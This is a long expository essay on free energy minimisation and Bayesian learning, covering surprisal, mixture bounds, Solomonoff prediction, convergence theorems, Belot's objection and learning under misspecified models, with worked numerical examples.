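Writers often explain free energy minimisation as the avoidance of surprise. In *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Understand Friston On Free Energy*, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander (2018) listed several such explanations he had found, including being less surprised by the world and resolving uncertainty. These explanations raise the well-known puzzle of why animals, if they minimise surprise, do not find a dark, quiet room and stay there.

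Eli Sennesh, then a doctoral student, replied in the comments that for Friston "surprise" always means surprisal under a generative model. He wrote that mistaking it for the self-information of the actual sense data "makes the whole thing fall apart". In the notation used here, he was distinguishing −ln P(o) from −ln P*(o). The average of −ln P*(o) is the entropy, which is low in a dark room, but whether the surprisal is also low depends on P. If an animal's model gives a low probability to feeling hungry, the hunger that comes with a long stay in the dark will have high surprisal, however predictable it is.

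A jammed sensor shows the difference between the two meanings. If the machine's sensor reads "A" forever, the readings have zero entropy, because anyone who knows about the fault can predict every one of them. The agent's model does not allow for faults, so even after a thousand readings the agent gives the next "A" a probability of only about 0.59, and each one has a surprisal of 0.52 nats.

Buckley, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *The free energy principle for action and perception*, switch from one meaning of surprisal to the other within a page. They first define it by the probability of sensory data in the organism's typical environment, which is given by P*. They then write that organisms keep a model of this environment and avoid events that are atypical "as measured by this model", which is P. They also say that organisms have to minimise free energy as a stand-in because the distribution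 of surprising events is generally unknowable. But free energy stands in for −ln P(o), which the agent could calculate from its own model with enough computing power, so using it doesn't solve the problem that the agent doesn't know P*.

The confusion matters for the claim that free energy is an upper bound on surprise. Free energy is an upper bound on surprisal under P for every observation, but on −ln P*(o) only on average. Suppose the second reading is "B" after a first reading of "A". Its real probability is 0.356, so −ln P*(o) is 1.03 nats. The agent expects the machine to switch more often than it does, and gives "B" a probability of 0.428. With Q(A) = 0.25, the agent's free energy is 0.85 nats, well below the 1.03 nats it is supposed to bound from above.

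Action makes the distinction more important still. Buckley and colleagues note that updating Q cannot lower surprisal, but that an organism can lower it indirectly by acting to change what it senses. If the agent pressed the reset button before the second reading, the machine would be in A and the average surprisal of that reading would fall from 0.66 to 0.50 nats. The agent's assumption about the staying probability would be as wrong as before; it would simply have stopped affecting the prediction. (Active inference agents choose actions by a related quantity, expected free energy, which concerns observations they have not yet made.)

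*A coalgebraic perspective on predictive processing* argues that if a model is wrong in some meaningful way, its free energy cannot fall to a satisfactory level, and the agent then needs to select or build a better model. But it is hard to know what level is satisfactory. An average surprisal of 0.66 nats could come from a good model of a noisy machine or a bad model of a predictable one, and the agent cannot tell which because it does not know the entropy. It can still compare two models on the same readings, because the entropy is then the same for both. With exact inference, the model with the lower average surprisal predicts better. For staying probabilities of 0.7 and 0.9, the averages differ by only 0.011 nats for the second reading of each pair, so the agent would need several hundred pairs, each from a fresh start of the machine, before the evidence became strong.

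## Learning when the real process is among the agent's hypotheses

The agent that gives some weight to staying probabilities of both 0.7 and 0.9 predicts the machine's readings with a weighted average of two models. This average is a generative model, P, and one of the two models in it may be the real process, P*. A set of hypotheses that contains the real process is *well specified*, or *realizable*. With such a set, the agent's predictions can come to match those of someone who knows P*, without the agent being told which hypothesis is right.

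### The mixture bound

Suppose the agent has a list of hypotheses, each of which gives a probability to every sequence of observations, and prior weights that add up to 1. The agent's probability for a sequence is the weighted sum of the probabilities under the hypotheses. If the real process is on the list with weight w, it contributes w P*(o₁,…,oₙ) to this sum. The other terms cannot be negative, so

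P(o₁,…,oₙ) ≥ w P*(o₁,…,oₙ).

Hutter, in *Convergence and Loss Bounds for Bayesian Sequence Prediction*, derives everything else from this inequality. Rearranging it and taking logarithms gives

ln [P*(o₁,…,oₙ) / P(o₁,…,oₙ)] ≤ ln(1/w).

The left-hand side is the agent's total surprisal minus the total surprisal of someone who knows P*. The probability of a sequence is the product of the probabilities of its steps, each given the earlier ones, so the logarithm splits into one term per step. Averaged over what the real process produces, the term for step t becomes the expected value of dₜ, the KL divergence from P* to P for the next observation. Therefore

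E[d₁] + E[d₂] + … + E[dₙ] ≤ ln(1/w),

where E is the average under P*. The number of steps does not appear on the right, so the limit holds for all time.

If the real process has a prior weight of 1/1000, the expected errors add up to at most ln 1000, or 6.9 nats. The expected error can therefore exceed 0.1 nats at no more than 69 steps, however long the agent runs. For the agent that gives 0.7 and 0.9 equal weight, the total is at most ln 2, or 0.69 nats, and the expected error for the second reading is 0.003 nats. For an agent certain of 0.7, the expected error is 0.011 nats for the second reading and 0.018 for the third, and the total grows without limit.

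The bound applies to an average over runs, but single runs rarely exceed it by much. Hutter (2007), in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, uses a related measure of error, the squared Hellinger distance, and shows that the total exceeds ln(1/w) by c or more with probability at most e^(−c/2). With a weight of 1/1000, the chance of a total above 16.9 is less than 1 per cent.

The bound does not determine when the errors will occur. Suppose an agent gives equal weight to the hypothesis that the sensor always reads "A" and the hypothesis that it reads "A" a million times and "B" from then on. If the first is true, the agent predicts perfectly for a million readings and then gives the next "A" a probability of only 0.5. That one prediction accounts for the entire 0.69 nats the bound allows. A long record of accurate predictions therefore does not guarantee that the next one will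 be accurate, even when the agent's hypotheses include the true one.

Good predictions also lead to good decisions, provided the decisions do not affect what the agent observes. Suppose each wrong guess about the next observation costs one point, and someone who knows P* would expect to make 10,000 wrong guesses over some period. By Hutter's loss bound, an agent that gave P* a weight of 1/1000 expects at most about 533 more. (An agent whose actions change its data needs separate treatment.)

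A list of hypotheses cannot include every possible value of a continuous quantity, such as a coin's bias. With a smooth prior over all values, each value has probability zero, so ln(1/w) is infinite. But values close to the true one predict almost as well. Hutter gives a bound on the total error for this case that, under some regularity conditions, grows as ½ ln n for each unknown parameter, where n is the number of observations. Because this growth is logarithmic, the average error per step still tends to zero. Going from a thousand observations to a million adds only about 3.5 nats per parameter to the bound.

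### Merging of opinions

The mixture bound covers predictions one step ahead. In 1962, David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a theorem about predictions of the entire future. It requires P* to be *absolutely continuous* with respect to P, meaning that any event with probability zero under P also has probability zero under P*. As QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions* states the theorem, the two forecasts of the future then *merge in total variation*, which means that, with probability 1 under P*, the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any future event tends to zero.

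Any agent that gives the real process a positive weight w meets the condition, because P(E) is at least w P*(E) for every event E. Miller and Sanchirico (1996), in *The Role of Absolute Continuity in "Merging of Opinions" and "Rational Learning"*, describe the condition as agreement about which events are possible. These events include facts about infinite sequences, so agreement about finite sequences is not enough. The agent certain of 0.7 and the engineer both think every finite sequence of readings is possible, but in the long run successive readings match 57.2 per cent of the time under the agent's model and 64.4 per cent under the engineer's. Each gives probability zero to the long-run frequency that the other considers certain, and their forecasts never merge.

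An agent with a smooth prior over a coin's bias also fails the condition. If the coin is fair, the long-run fraction of heads will be exactly one half, but the agent gives that exact limit probability zero, however many tosses it has seen. Its predictions for the next toss still approach 0.5, so an agent can predict well in the short term without merging in Blackwell and Dubins's sense. Their theorem gives no rate of convergence, whereas the mixture bound limits the total error from the first step.

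Two agents with different priors are also both sure that their forecasts will merge if each prior is absolutely continuous with respect to the other. The merged forecasts can still be wrong. For example, suppose a machine stays put with probability 0.9, but two agents consider only the probabilities 0.6 and 0.7, with different weights. Both would come to favour 0.7 after enough readings.

*Convergence of opinions* (2023) proves a betting version of the theorem that does not assume either forecaster's probabilities are correct. If the two forecasters' predictions do not converge in total variation, a gambler can discredit at least one forecaster by betting successfully against the forecasts. The result does not identify in advance which forecaster will be discredited.

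### Solomonoff's predictor

The mixture bound helps only if the real process is among the agent's hypotheses, so there is reason to include as many hypotheses as possible. In 1964, Ray Solomonoff proposed including every computable process, whether deterministic or random. In Hutter's presentation, a process gets a weight w of 2^(−K), where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. This gives simpler processes more weight but excludes none. Since ln(1/w) is K ln 2, the agent's total expected error is at most about 0.69 nats for each bit of the description, or 693 nats for a process that takes 1,000 bits to describe.

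*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) explains that when the real process is deterministic, the same quantity is an upper bound on the total probability that the predictor ever gives to wrong continuations. Hutter adds that no other prior with a short description can improve on the bound by more than a constant. He also says that a physical system outside the set would overturn the Church–Turing thesis, the claim that computers can carry out any effective procedure.

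However, nobody can compute the predictor, because some programs run forever without giving an answer and no algorithm can identify all of them. The mathematician Leonid Levin slightly enlarged Solomonoff's set of hypotheses so that a computer can approximate the mixture's probability for a sequence from below, but it can't calculate how close the approximation is.

A predictor that succeeds on every computable sequence must be uncomputable, however it is designed. For any forecasting program, one can write a second program that runs the first and always outputs the symbol to which the first assigns lower probability. The output is a computable sequence on which the forecaster does badly at every step.

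Solomonoff maintained, in a 2009 abstract reproduced in *Abstracts of Selected Publications*, that the method's incomputability "in no way inhibits its use for practical prediction". This is true in that people can build approximations, but an approximation that considers only programs that finish within a second includes fewer processes, and the mixture bound then covers only those. The abstract also mentions the method's subjectivity. K depends on which universal computer runs the programs. Changing the computer alters K by at most a constant that is the same for all processes, but a contrived choice of computer can make that constant enormous.

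### What the prior guarantees

The mixture bound assumes that the real process is among the agent's hypotheses, and it takes averages under P*. Other well-known theorems take averages under the agent's own prior. They show that a Bayesian agent must expect to succeed, but it can still fail.

Joseph Doob's consistency theorem of 1949 is one of them. Doob only outlined the proof, and Miller (2018) gives it in full in *A detailed treatment of Doob's theorem*. Suppose an agent does not know the staying probability, θ, and watches many pairs of readings, each from a fresh start of the machine. In the long run, a share 0.32 + 0.36θ of the pairs will agree. This share is different for every θ, so θ is *identifiable*, as the theorem requires. The agent's posterior will therefore concentrate around the true θ for every value of θ, except perhaps those in a set with prior probability zero.

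The proof uses the fact that a Bayesian agent cannot expect its beliefs to move in a particular direction. For example, its present probability that θ lies between 0.85 and 0.95 equals the probability it expects, on average, to have later. A sequence with this property is a *martingale*, and a bounded martingale converges to a limit with probability 1. The share of pairs that agree in an infinite series would determine θ exactly, so the limit must be 1 if θ is in the interval and 0 if it is not.

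The set of exceptions can be very large. If an agent is certain that θ is 0.7, all other values together have prior probability zero, so the theorem applies to this agent but guarantees nothing about a machine whose θ is 0.9. Miller accepts that the theorem is of little use for a badly chosen prior, but objects that this criticism misses the point. With a prior that spreads smoothly over all values of a few parameters, the exceptions have zero total length or volume. Even so, nobody can tell from the theorem whether a particular value is an exception. *Posterior Consistency in Parametric Models via a Tighter Notion of Identifiability* (2025) calls this the theorem's major drawback.

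Doob's theorem says that a Bayesian agent's posterior converges on the true hypothesis when the hypotheses are identifiable, except possibly on a set of hypotheses with prior probability zero. A hypothesis with positive prior weight cannot belong to such a set, so if the agent has a list of hypotheses with positive weights, the result holds for every identifiable hypothesis on the list. The theorem may not cover the true hypothesis when its prior probability is zero, either because the agent has excluded it or because it is one point in a continuum.

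A weather forecaster is well calibrated if, for example, it rains on 30 per cent of the days for which the forecast was 30 per cent. Dawid (1982), in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, proves that a coherent Bayesian expects to be well calibrated, and considers what he calls the "destructive implications" of this for the theory of coherence. Oakes (1985) explains that "expects" here means with probability 1 under the forecaster's own initial prior. The agent certain of 0.7 is sure that its forecast of how often readings agree will prove right in the long run, but the forecast can still be wrong.

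Oakes also proves that no prior is self-calibrating in Dawid's sense, which would require the forecaster to be well calibrated whatever happened. Any forecaster would fail if it snowed on exactly the days when they gave snow a probability below 0.5, because their forecasts would be too low on every snowy day and too high on every day without snow. Yet the forecaster gives probability zero to a failure of calibration. According to *A Subjectivist View of Calibration* (Kadane and Lichtenstein, 1982), a coherent forecaster who knows all the earlier outcomes always expects to be calibrated, but one who does not know them can expect it only under further conditions.

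### Observations and hidden structure

All these results depend on differences between hypotheses that show up in the observations. Suppose the machine picks its state at random at each step, with a staying probability of 0.5, and the agent knows this but is unsure whether the sensor is right 80 or 90 per cent of the time. Under both hypotheses the readings are like tosses of a fair coin, so the agent assigns them the correct probabilities from the start and its total error is zero. But it never learns how reliable the sensor is. If it started with equal weights, it gives state A a probability of 0.85 after every "A", while the reference posterior is 0.8 or 0.9, depending on the sensor's true reliability.

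Belot (2013), in *Bayesian Orgulity*, gives an even simpler case, in which someone has to work out from the results of a series of coin tosses whether the coin is a nickel, a dime or a quarter. The assumption of identifiability rules out such cases, but it can be hard to establish for a complicated model. *Bayesian Deep Generative Models for Multiplex Networks with Multiscale Overlapping Clusters* (2024) notes that, for its own model, the standard theorem shows only that the posterior converges to the right distribution of the data, and that a separate argument is needed for the model's parameters.

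Doob's theorem also concerns fixed quantities. *Robust Control under Stationary Ambiguity* (2026) states it for a hidden variable that keeps its initial value while observations accumulate, so uncertainty about the variable can shrink to zero. The theorem does not guarantee that uncertainty about the machine's changing state will shrink in this way.

### Problems with infinitely many unknowns

A prior's support is the set of hypotheses whose every neighbourhood, however small, has positive probability. Belot reports David Freedman's 1963 results on repeated independent trials. If each trial has finitely many possible outcomes, as with a die, the posterior converges to the true chances exactly when they are in the prior's support. This holds even for smooth priors that give every individual hypothesis probability zero.

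With infinitely many possible outcomes, having the true hypothesis in the prior's support does not guarantee that the agent converges to it. Freedman showed that for any two hypotheses, there is a prior with the first in its support that leads the agent to become certain of the second when the first is true. In one mathematical sense of "typical", which Belot also uses in his argument, a typical prior has every hypothesis in its support, yet an agent with that prior fails to converge to the truth when a typical hypothesis is true.

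These counterexamples do not conflict with the mixture bound, because in them the true hypothesis has prior probability zero. The prior gives positive probability to hypotheses close to the truth, where "close" means that they agree with it about any given finite set of outcomes. Such hypotheses can still differ greatly from the truth on the infinitely many rare outcomes, so the KL divergence between the two can be infinite.

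Diaconis and Freedman (1986), in *On the Consistency of Bayes Estimates*, found what they call "fairly natural" counterexamples to consistency in the problem of estimating the location of a distribution whose shape is also unknown. Even the Dirichlet prior, a standard choice for an unknown distribution, can lead to inconsistent estimates. Earlier, Freedman and Diaconis (1983), in *On Inconsistent Bayes Estimates in the Discrete Case*, studied priors over distributions on the whole numbers. They showed that a prior that leads to the truth can stop doing so when positive weight is added to one particular distribution, as could happen if an agent gave some extra credence to a favourite theory.

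*Consistency of Bayes estimates for nonparametric regression* (Diaconis and Freedman, 1998) considers an agent that has to learn how a response depends on an infinite list of yes-or-no characteristics. The agent's prior is a mixture of models that use only the first characteristic, the first two, and so on. If the prior within each model is normal, the estimates are consistent for every possible relationship, but they are generally inconsistent if it is flat, which many people would choose to express ignorance.

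Lorraine Schwartz's 1965 theorem gives two conditions that work in many of these problems. As *Asymptotic normality, concentration, and coverage of generalized posteriors* (2019) explains, the prior must give positive probability to every KL neighbourhood of the truth, meaning the hypotheses whose predictions are within a given KL divergence of the true ones. There must also be statistical tests that can tell the truth from more distant hypotheses. The guarantee then holds for every true hypothesis that meets the conditions, with no unknown set of exceptions. An agent still can't check the first condition for the actual world without knowing P*, but a designer can check it for all the processes that seem plausible.

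### Belot's objection

Belot argues that the convergence theorems are an embarrassment for Bayesians. He considers agents that see an infinite sequence of binary digits one at a time and have to decide whether the whole sequence has some property, such as being periodic, that no finite part of it can settle.

Whether the machine's sensor will eventually jam for good is a question of this type. An agent might give probability 0.5 to the hypothesis that the readings will always be like tosses of a fair coin, and 0.5 to the hypothesis that they will be like this only until some unknown time, after which the sensor repeats one reading. A long run of "A" raises the probability of jamming above 0.5, and a single "B" then brings it back below. If the readings consist of ever longer runs of "A", each broken by one "B", the sensor never jams, but the agent keeps changing its mind forever. The agent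 assigns probability zero to the set of all sequences that would make it fail in such ways.

Belot proves that every prior fails on infinitely many sequences. He calls a prior open-minded if further data could always move the agent's probability to either side of 0.5, and such priors fail on typical sequences. "Typical" can be understood through a game in which two players build a sequence by taking turns to add a block of digits of any length. A set of sequences is typical if the second player can always force the result into it. Against an open-minded agent, the second player can add digits on every turn that first raise the agent's probability of jamming above 0.5 and then lower it below 0.5.

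He grants that no other method could do better on these problems, but objects that Bayesian agents have to be certain of success. Someone might reasonably adopt a prior while thinking there is some chance that it will never lead to the truth, but Bayesianism makes that combination incoherent. He also rejects the suggestion that rational agents should avoid open-minded priors. An astronomer who suspects that a moon's rotation is chaotic, but thinks it might be periodic with a very long period, has no reason to think that some finite set of data would settle the matter permanently.

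Huttegger (2015), in *Bayesian Convergence to the Truth and the Metaphysics of Possible Worlds*, replies that we should think of convergence as learning from an arbitrarily large but finite number of observations. This makes the agent seem much less arrogant. After any given number of readings, it can assign a substantial probability to being wrong about the jam, and can admit that it does not know when it will be right. It is certain only about the infinite limit, which nobody ever reaches. However, Belot's formal result stands, and the agent still calculates its chances of error at each finite stage from its own prior.

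In *Bayesian humility*, Elga (2015) argues that Bayesians can reject a premise of the convergence theorems, *countable additivity*. This is the rule that the probability that one of an infinite list of mutually exclusive events occurs is the sum of their probabilities. Without it, an agent can assign probability zero to each whole number being drawn in a lottery and still be certain that one will be drawn. An agent that accepts additivity only for finite lists is free to doubt its own convergence, even to an extreme degree.

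Elga has shown that Bayesians may be humble, but *Deceptive Credences* (2020) shows that the priors he proposed, and those Nielsen and Stewart proposed later, support deceptive beliefs, which converge to certainty in a false hypothesis. Giving up countable additivity also means giving up the standard proofs of convergence in the cases where convergence is welcome.

In *Standards for Modest Bayesian Credences*, Kadane, Schervish and colleagues argue that Belot's typical sequences don't deserve so much attention. In the game, the second player could also keep alternating between adding enough "A"s to bring their share above 99 per cent and enough "B"s to bring it below 1 per cent. Typical sequences therefore have no long-run frequencies. An agent that gave probability 1 to everything typical would be certain, before seeing any readings, that the frequencies would never settle. Kadane and colleagues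 conclude that the standard is self-defeating, because it is meant to ensure modesty but requires extreme opinions.

This is a good reason not to treat "typical" as a measure of how likely failure is. Typical failure is also less widespread than Belot's examples might suggest. *Pride and Probability* identifies several natural classes of problems in which convergence is typical, although every sufficiently complex class contains problems in which it is not. But Belot's point about certainty does not depend on typicality, because every prior in his problem fails on some sequences, and a countably additive agent has to assign the set of those sequences probability zero.

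Kadane and colleagues propose that modesty should instead mean willingness to let new evidence resolve disagreements with other investigators, and they use Blackwell and Dubins's theorem to identify when it can. By this standard, an agent certain of 0.7 and an engineer certain of 0.9 are immodest, since no shared evidence will make them agree. Two agents that consider only 0.6 and 0.7 would count as modest, but they would come to agree on a wrong value.

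## Learning when every hypothesis is false

Agents rarely have the real process among their hypotheses, partly because models are simplifications. In a real factory, a machine's staying probability would drift with temperature and wear, so no constant value would be exactly right.

An agent that is part of the world it models also has to fit its models inside that world. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, contrast this with traditional theories, which place the agent outside its environment, where it can model everything in detail. An embedded agent cannot store a complete description of its environment's state, because the environment contains the agent's memory and much else. The laws of the environment might be short enough to write down, but in general the agent could not work out their consequences in time, because it would have to simulate a world that includes itself.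 *The World Is Bigger!* (2025) formalizes this idea by treating the environment as a universal computer and the agent as one of the computations it runs.

A larger set of hypotheses does not remove the problem. AIXI, an idealised agent that chooses actions using a mixture like Solomonoff's, considers every environment whose probabilities a computer can approximate from below, but AIXI itself is too complex to belong to this class. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) concludes that if the environment contains a second AIXI, the real process is not among the first one's hypotheses, and theorems that assume it is do not apply.

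### The least bad hypothesis

Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, showed that when every hypothesis is false, the posterior concentrates, under certain conditions, on the hypotheses with the least KL divergence from the real process. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, proved a similar result for problems with infinitely many unknowns.

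The reason is easiest to see with two hypotheses, G and H, and independent observations. Each observation o adds ln [G(o)/H(o)] to the log odds in favour of G. The average addition under the real process is

KL(P*‖H) − KL(P*‖G).

If G has the smaller divergence, the log odds drift towards G at a constant average rate, so the odds in favour of G grow exponentially, whether or not G is true.

Suppose a coin is fair, but an agent considers only two hypotheses, that the probability of heads is 0.3 or 0.6, and gives them equal weight. Each head doubles the odds on 0.6, and each tail multiplies them by 4/7. The KL divergence from the true distribution is 0.087 nats per toss for 0.3 and 0.020 for 0.6, so the log odds on 0.6 grow by 0.067 per toss on average. After 200 tosses the expected log odds are 13.4, which corresponds to odds of about 630,000 to 1. The agent is practically certain of a false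 hypothesis, and nothing in its posterior shows that the hypothesis is false.

The agent's predictions are nevertheless about as good as its list of hypotheses allows. The inequality behind the mixture bound holds even for false hypotheses, so whatever produces the data, the agent's total surprisal exceeds that of any hypothesis with weight w by at most ln(1/w). But if the best hypothesis is false, more data does not correct its errors. In the long run, the agent whose hypotheses are 0.3 and 0.6 averages about 0.020 nats more surprisal per toss than someone who knows that the coin is fair.

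A hypothesis can also predict well while describing the hidden states badly. Suppose the agent watching the two-state machine is wrongly certain that the staying probability is 0.7 and has to learn how reliable the sensor is. It watches many pairs of readings, each from a fresh start, and 64.4 per cent of the pairs agree. Under the agent's assumption, this would happen if the sensor were right 92 per cent of the time, so the agent comes to believe that it is. The agent now predicts the pairs perfectly, but after a single "A" it gives state A a probability of 0.92, while the reference posterior is 0.80.

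(If the agent's actions affect its data, the closest hypothesis may depend on what it does, which is the idea behind what economists call a Berk–Nash equilibrium.)

### When two hypotheses are equally bad

Berk also showed that several hypotheses can remain plausible, and that the posterior may then never converge. This happens if the agent considers only 0.25 and 0.75 as the fair coin's probability of heads. Each head multiplies the odds on 0.75 by three, and each tail divides them by three. The log odds therefore follow a random walk with steps of ln 3 and no drift.

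After 100 tosses, the difference between the numbers of heads and tails has a standard deviation of 10, and a difference of 10 gives odds of 3¹⁰, or 59,049 to 1. In more than a third of runs, the agent will be at least this confident in one of the two hypotheses, although they are equally far from the truth. The difference is a random walk that returns to zero infinitely often with probability 1, so the hypothesis the agent favours will keep changing forever, though the waits between changes tend to get longer.

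An exact tie is unusual, but a near tie can be hard to tell from an exact one for a long time. With hypotheses of 0.25 and 0.74, the second is slightly closer to the truth, but the expected log odds in its favour take about 7,000 tosses to exceed one standard deviation.

Learning also makes this agent's predictions worse. With equal weights on 0.25 and 0.75, it starts by giving heads a probability of 0.5, which is exactly right. After one head it gives 0.625, and when the odds reach 59,049 to 1 in favour of 0.75, it gives practically 0.75. The equal average of the two hypotheses describes the coin better than either alone, but Bayes' rule shifts weight towards whichever hypothesis has predicted the flips better so far, even if this makes the average less accurate.

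### Credible intervals of the wrong width

When an unknown is continuous, people often report a *credible interval*, a range that contains, say, 95 per cent of the posterior probability. If the model is true and smooth, with finitely many parameters, the Bernstein–von Mises theorem gives a reason to trust such intervals. With enough data, the posterior is close to a normal distribution centred on the estimate that makes the data most probable. A 95 per cent credible interval then contains the true value in about 95 per cent of repeated experiments.

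Kleijn and van der Vaart (2012) proved in *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification* that when the model is false, the posterior is still close to normal and shrinks towards the parameter value with the least KL divergence from the real process. But the interval can have the wrong width. The posterior's width depends on how sharply the KL divergence rises around its minimum. How much the estimate varies from one data set to the next also depends on the real variability of the data. The two match when the model is true, but may differ otherwise.

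Their example is an agent that estimates the mean of its measurements and wrongly assumes a variance of 1. Its 95 per cent interval extends 1.96/√n on either side of the average of n measurements. If the real standard deviation is 3, the interval is a third as wide as it should be and contains the real mean in only about 49 per cent of experiments. If the real standard deviation is 0.5, the interval is twice as wide as it should be and almost always contains the mean. More data do not help, because the reported interval and the correct one shrink at the same rate.

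*Misspecified Bernstein-Von Mises theorem for hierarchical models* (2023) extends the result to models with several layers of unknowns, whose credible intervals can also be too narrow or too wide. Statisticians can correct the width with the "sandwich" formula, which combines the curvature of the KL divergence with the real variability of the data. *Variational bagging* (2025) proposes another remedy for agents that use variational inference. Even with the correct width, an interval only locates the best value within a false model, so in the sensor example it would still be centred on 92 per cent.

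### A regression that goes wrong

The conditions that Berk's theorem requires can fail in ordinary statistical problems. Grünwald and van Ommen (2017), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, tested this with simulated data. Their Bayesian learner predicted a number, Y, from 50 other numbers, X₁ to X₅₀, by averaging over 51 models. The first model used none of the X's, the second used only X₁, the third used X₁ and X₂, and so on up to all 50. Every model assumed that Y equals a weighted sum of its X's plus normal noise with constant variance.

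Y was actually 0.1 times the sum of the first four X's, plus noise. In the version where the model was true, the noise had a variance of 1/40. In the other version, each data point depended on a fair coin flip. On heads, all the X's and Y were zero. On tails, the X's varied as before and the noise had a variance of 1/20. The noise variance still averaged 1/40 but was no longer constant, so all 51 models were false.

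One of the models was still an excellent approximation. It used four X's with the right weights and a variance of 1/40. It had the lowest KL divergence from the real process, the smallest squared prediction error any predictor could achieve, and a correct estimate of its own average error. A Bayesian learner ought to find this model, and the points at zero lie exactly on the line it has to learn.

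Averaged over 30 runs, standard Bayes performed excellently when the model was true. When the model was false, the posterior moved to models with far too many X's, and its predictions were overconfident and had large squared errors. Standard Bayes recovered only at large sample sizes. Raising the maximum number of X's from 50 to 100 made recovery take much longer, but made almost no difference when the model was true. Grünwald and van Ommen suspect that with an unlimited number of X's it would never recover, but they have not proved this.

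The explanation is the same as for the coin, which 0.25 and 0.75 together described better than either did alone. No single model can have little noise at zero and more elsewhere, but a mixture of many models can. At zero the weights on the X's do not matter, so models with different weights make similar predictions. Away from zero their predictions differ, which spreads out the mixture's prediction. The mixture can therefore be closer to the real process than the best single model is, even though most of the models in it are bad. Grünwald and van Ommen call this *hypercompression*. In one run, after about 90 data points, the mixture's total surprisal was far below that of the best single model. Under the learner's own prior and model, the probability of a gap that large was less than e⁻³⁰.

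So the failure depends on the task. In an earlier, longer version of the paper, Grünwald and van Ommen (2014) remark that standard Bayes is fine for someone who cares only about surprisal. But people usually fit a regression to learn the relationship between X and Y, and standard Bayes did badly at that. The choice of prior didn't cause the failure in the way it does in Diaconis and Freedman's counterexamples, since the best model here can have a large prior probability.

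Grünwald and van Ommen admit that they chose the data "evilly". When the easy points were only close to zero, the effects were smaller but persisted, and one recommended prior avoided the problem until the share of easy points rose further above a half. They also cite a preliminary study by Rianne de Heide in which standard Bayes overfitted real data on Seattle temperatures and London air pollution. The experiments show that the problem can arise in a standard model, but they don't measure how common it is.

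### Tempering the likelihood

One remedy is to learn more slowly. A *tempered* posterior raises the likelihood to a power η between 0 and 1 before multiplying it by the prior:

tempered posterior ∝ prior × likelihood^η.

With η = 1 this is Bayes' rule, and with η = 0 the agent learns nothing. For the fair coin with hypotheses of 0.25 and 0.75, an imbalance of one standard deviation after 100 tosses gives odds of 3 to 1 when η is 0.1, instead of 59,049 to 1. But after 10,000 tosses, an imbalance of one standard deviation gives odds of 59,049 to 1 even with η at 0.1, so tempering only postpones the false confidence. Tempering helps more in the regression. Grünwald and van Ommen show that, for small enough η, the tempered posterior equals an ordinary posterior in a different, well-specified model, so the usual convergence theorems apply and the posterior concentrates on the best approximation.

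The right η depends on the real process, which the agent does not know. Choosing η by Bayesian methods fails because they favor the hypercompression that causes the problem. Grünwald's *SafeBayes* algorithm tries a range of values, in these experiments from 1 down to 1/256. For each η, it computes the tempered posterior before each data point, using only the earlier points, and then averages the new point's surprisal over single hypotheses drawn from that posterior. It adds up these averages across the data and chooses the η with the lowest total. Because each hypothesis is scored separately, an η does not get a better score when bad hypotheses predict well only as a mixture.

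In the regressions with the false model, SafeBayes did far better than standard Bayes. It needed about twice as many data points as it did with the true model, as one would expect when half of the points carry little information. When the model was true, SafeBayes did slightly worse than standard Bayes in the main experiment, but it did better in a second one because the real weights were much smaller than the prior implied. A small η generally slows learning by a factor of roughly 1/η. Tempering also gives the agent no new hypotheses. Grünwald and van Ommen's *Supplementary material* acknowledges that SafeBayes cannot handle some problems with false models.

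### Checking the model and expanding it

An alternative is to find out that the model is wrong and replace it. In *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, Gelman and Shalizi (2010) argue that successful Bayesian statisticians already work this way, fitting a model, looking for ways it fails, and revising it. *Many perspectives on Deborah Mayo's "Statistical Inference as Severe Testing"* (2019) calls Gelman's version "falsificationist Bayesianism" and traces it partly to Karl Popper, who held that scientists should expose their claims to severe tests.

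The usual tool is a *posterior predictive check*. The statistician simulates new data sets from the fitted model and compares some feature of them with the real data. Suppose the agent that considers only the biases 0.25 and 0.75 sees 500 heads in 1,000 tosses. Its hypotheses predict about 250 or 750 heads, with a standard deviation of about 14, so the real number is about 18 standard deviations from either prediction. No simulated data set will have close to 500 heads. The agent can then expand the model, for example by allowing every bias between 0 and 1.

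A check can detect a failure only in the feature it examines. The agent that wrongly believes its sensor is 92 per cent reliable would pass any check on how often two successive readings agree, because it chose that reliability to match that rate. It would fail a check on how often the first and third readings of longer runs agree, because they agree 61.5 per cent of the time and its model predicts 55.8 per cent.

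The result of checking a model against data is often a *p-value*, here the probability that simulated data would be more extreme than the real data. If the same data were used to fit the model, it has already adapted to them, so these p-values tend to cluster around one half even when nothing is wrong, and a moderately bad model can go undetected. The epidemiologist Sander Greenland raised the calibration of these p-values with Gelman. In *Discussion with Sander Greenland on posterior predictive checks*, Gelman (2014) replied that he saw no calibration problem, because the p-value is simply the probability it is defined to be, and that he prefers graphs for such comparisons. His answer suits a statistician exploring how a model fails, but an automatic agent that must decide when to abandon its model needs to know how often the check will raise a false alarm or miss a real fault.

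Someone also has to propose the new model. Gelman and Shalizi describe model checking and revision as crucial, but outside the scope of Bayesian confirmation theory. A hypothesis added after the agent sees the data had no weight in the original prior, so the mixture bound does not cover the period before it was added. An agent that invents hypotheses to fit data it has already seen can also overfit. Kruschke (2013), in *Posterior predictive checks can and should be Bayesian*, wants to keep model checking within Bayesian inference, but agrees that it is needed because a posterior cannot show whether even the best available parameter values fit the data well.

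### Hypotheses that are sets of distributions

Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed *infra-Bayesianism* for agents whose hypotheses cannot include a complete description of the world. In this theory, a hypothesis can be a set of probability distributions. For example, an agent might suppose only that the probability of heads on each toss lies between 0.25 and 0.75. This hypothesis is true of a fair coin and of a coin whose bias changes within that range from toss to toss for reasons the agent could never model. The agent judges each action by its worst expected result under any distribution in the set, without assigning probabilities to the distributions themselves, and chooses the action whose worst expected result is best.

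This caution can make the agent turn down profitable bets. Suppose someone offers it a ticket that costs 0.40 and pays 1 if the coin lands heads. In the worst case the ticket is worth 0.25, so the agent declines. It also declines the same offer on tails, although either ticket would have earned 0.10 on average.

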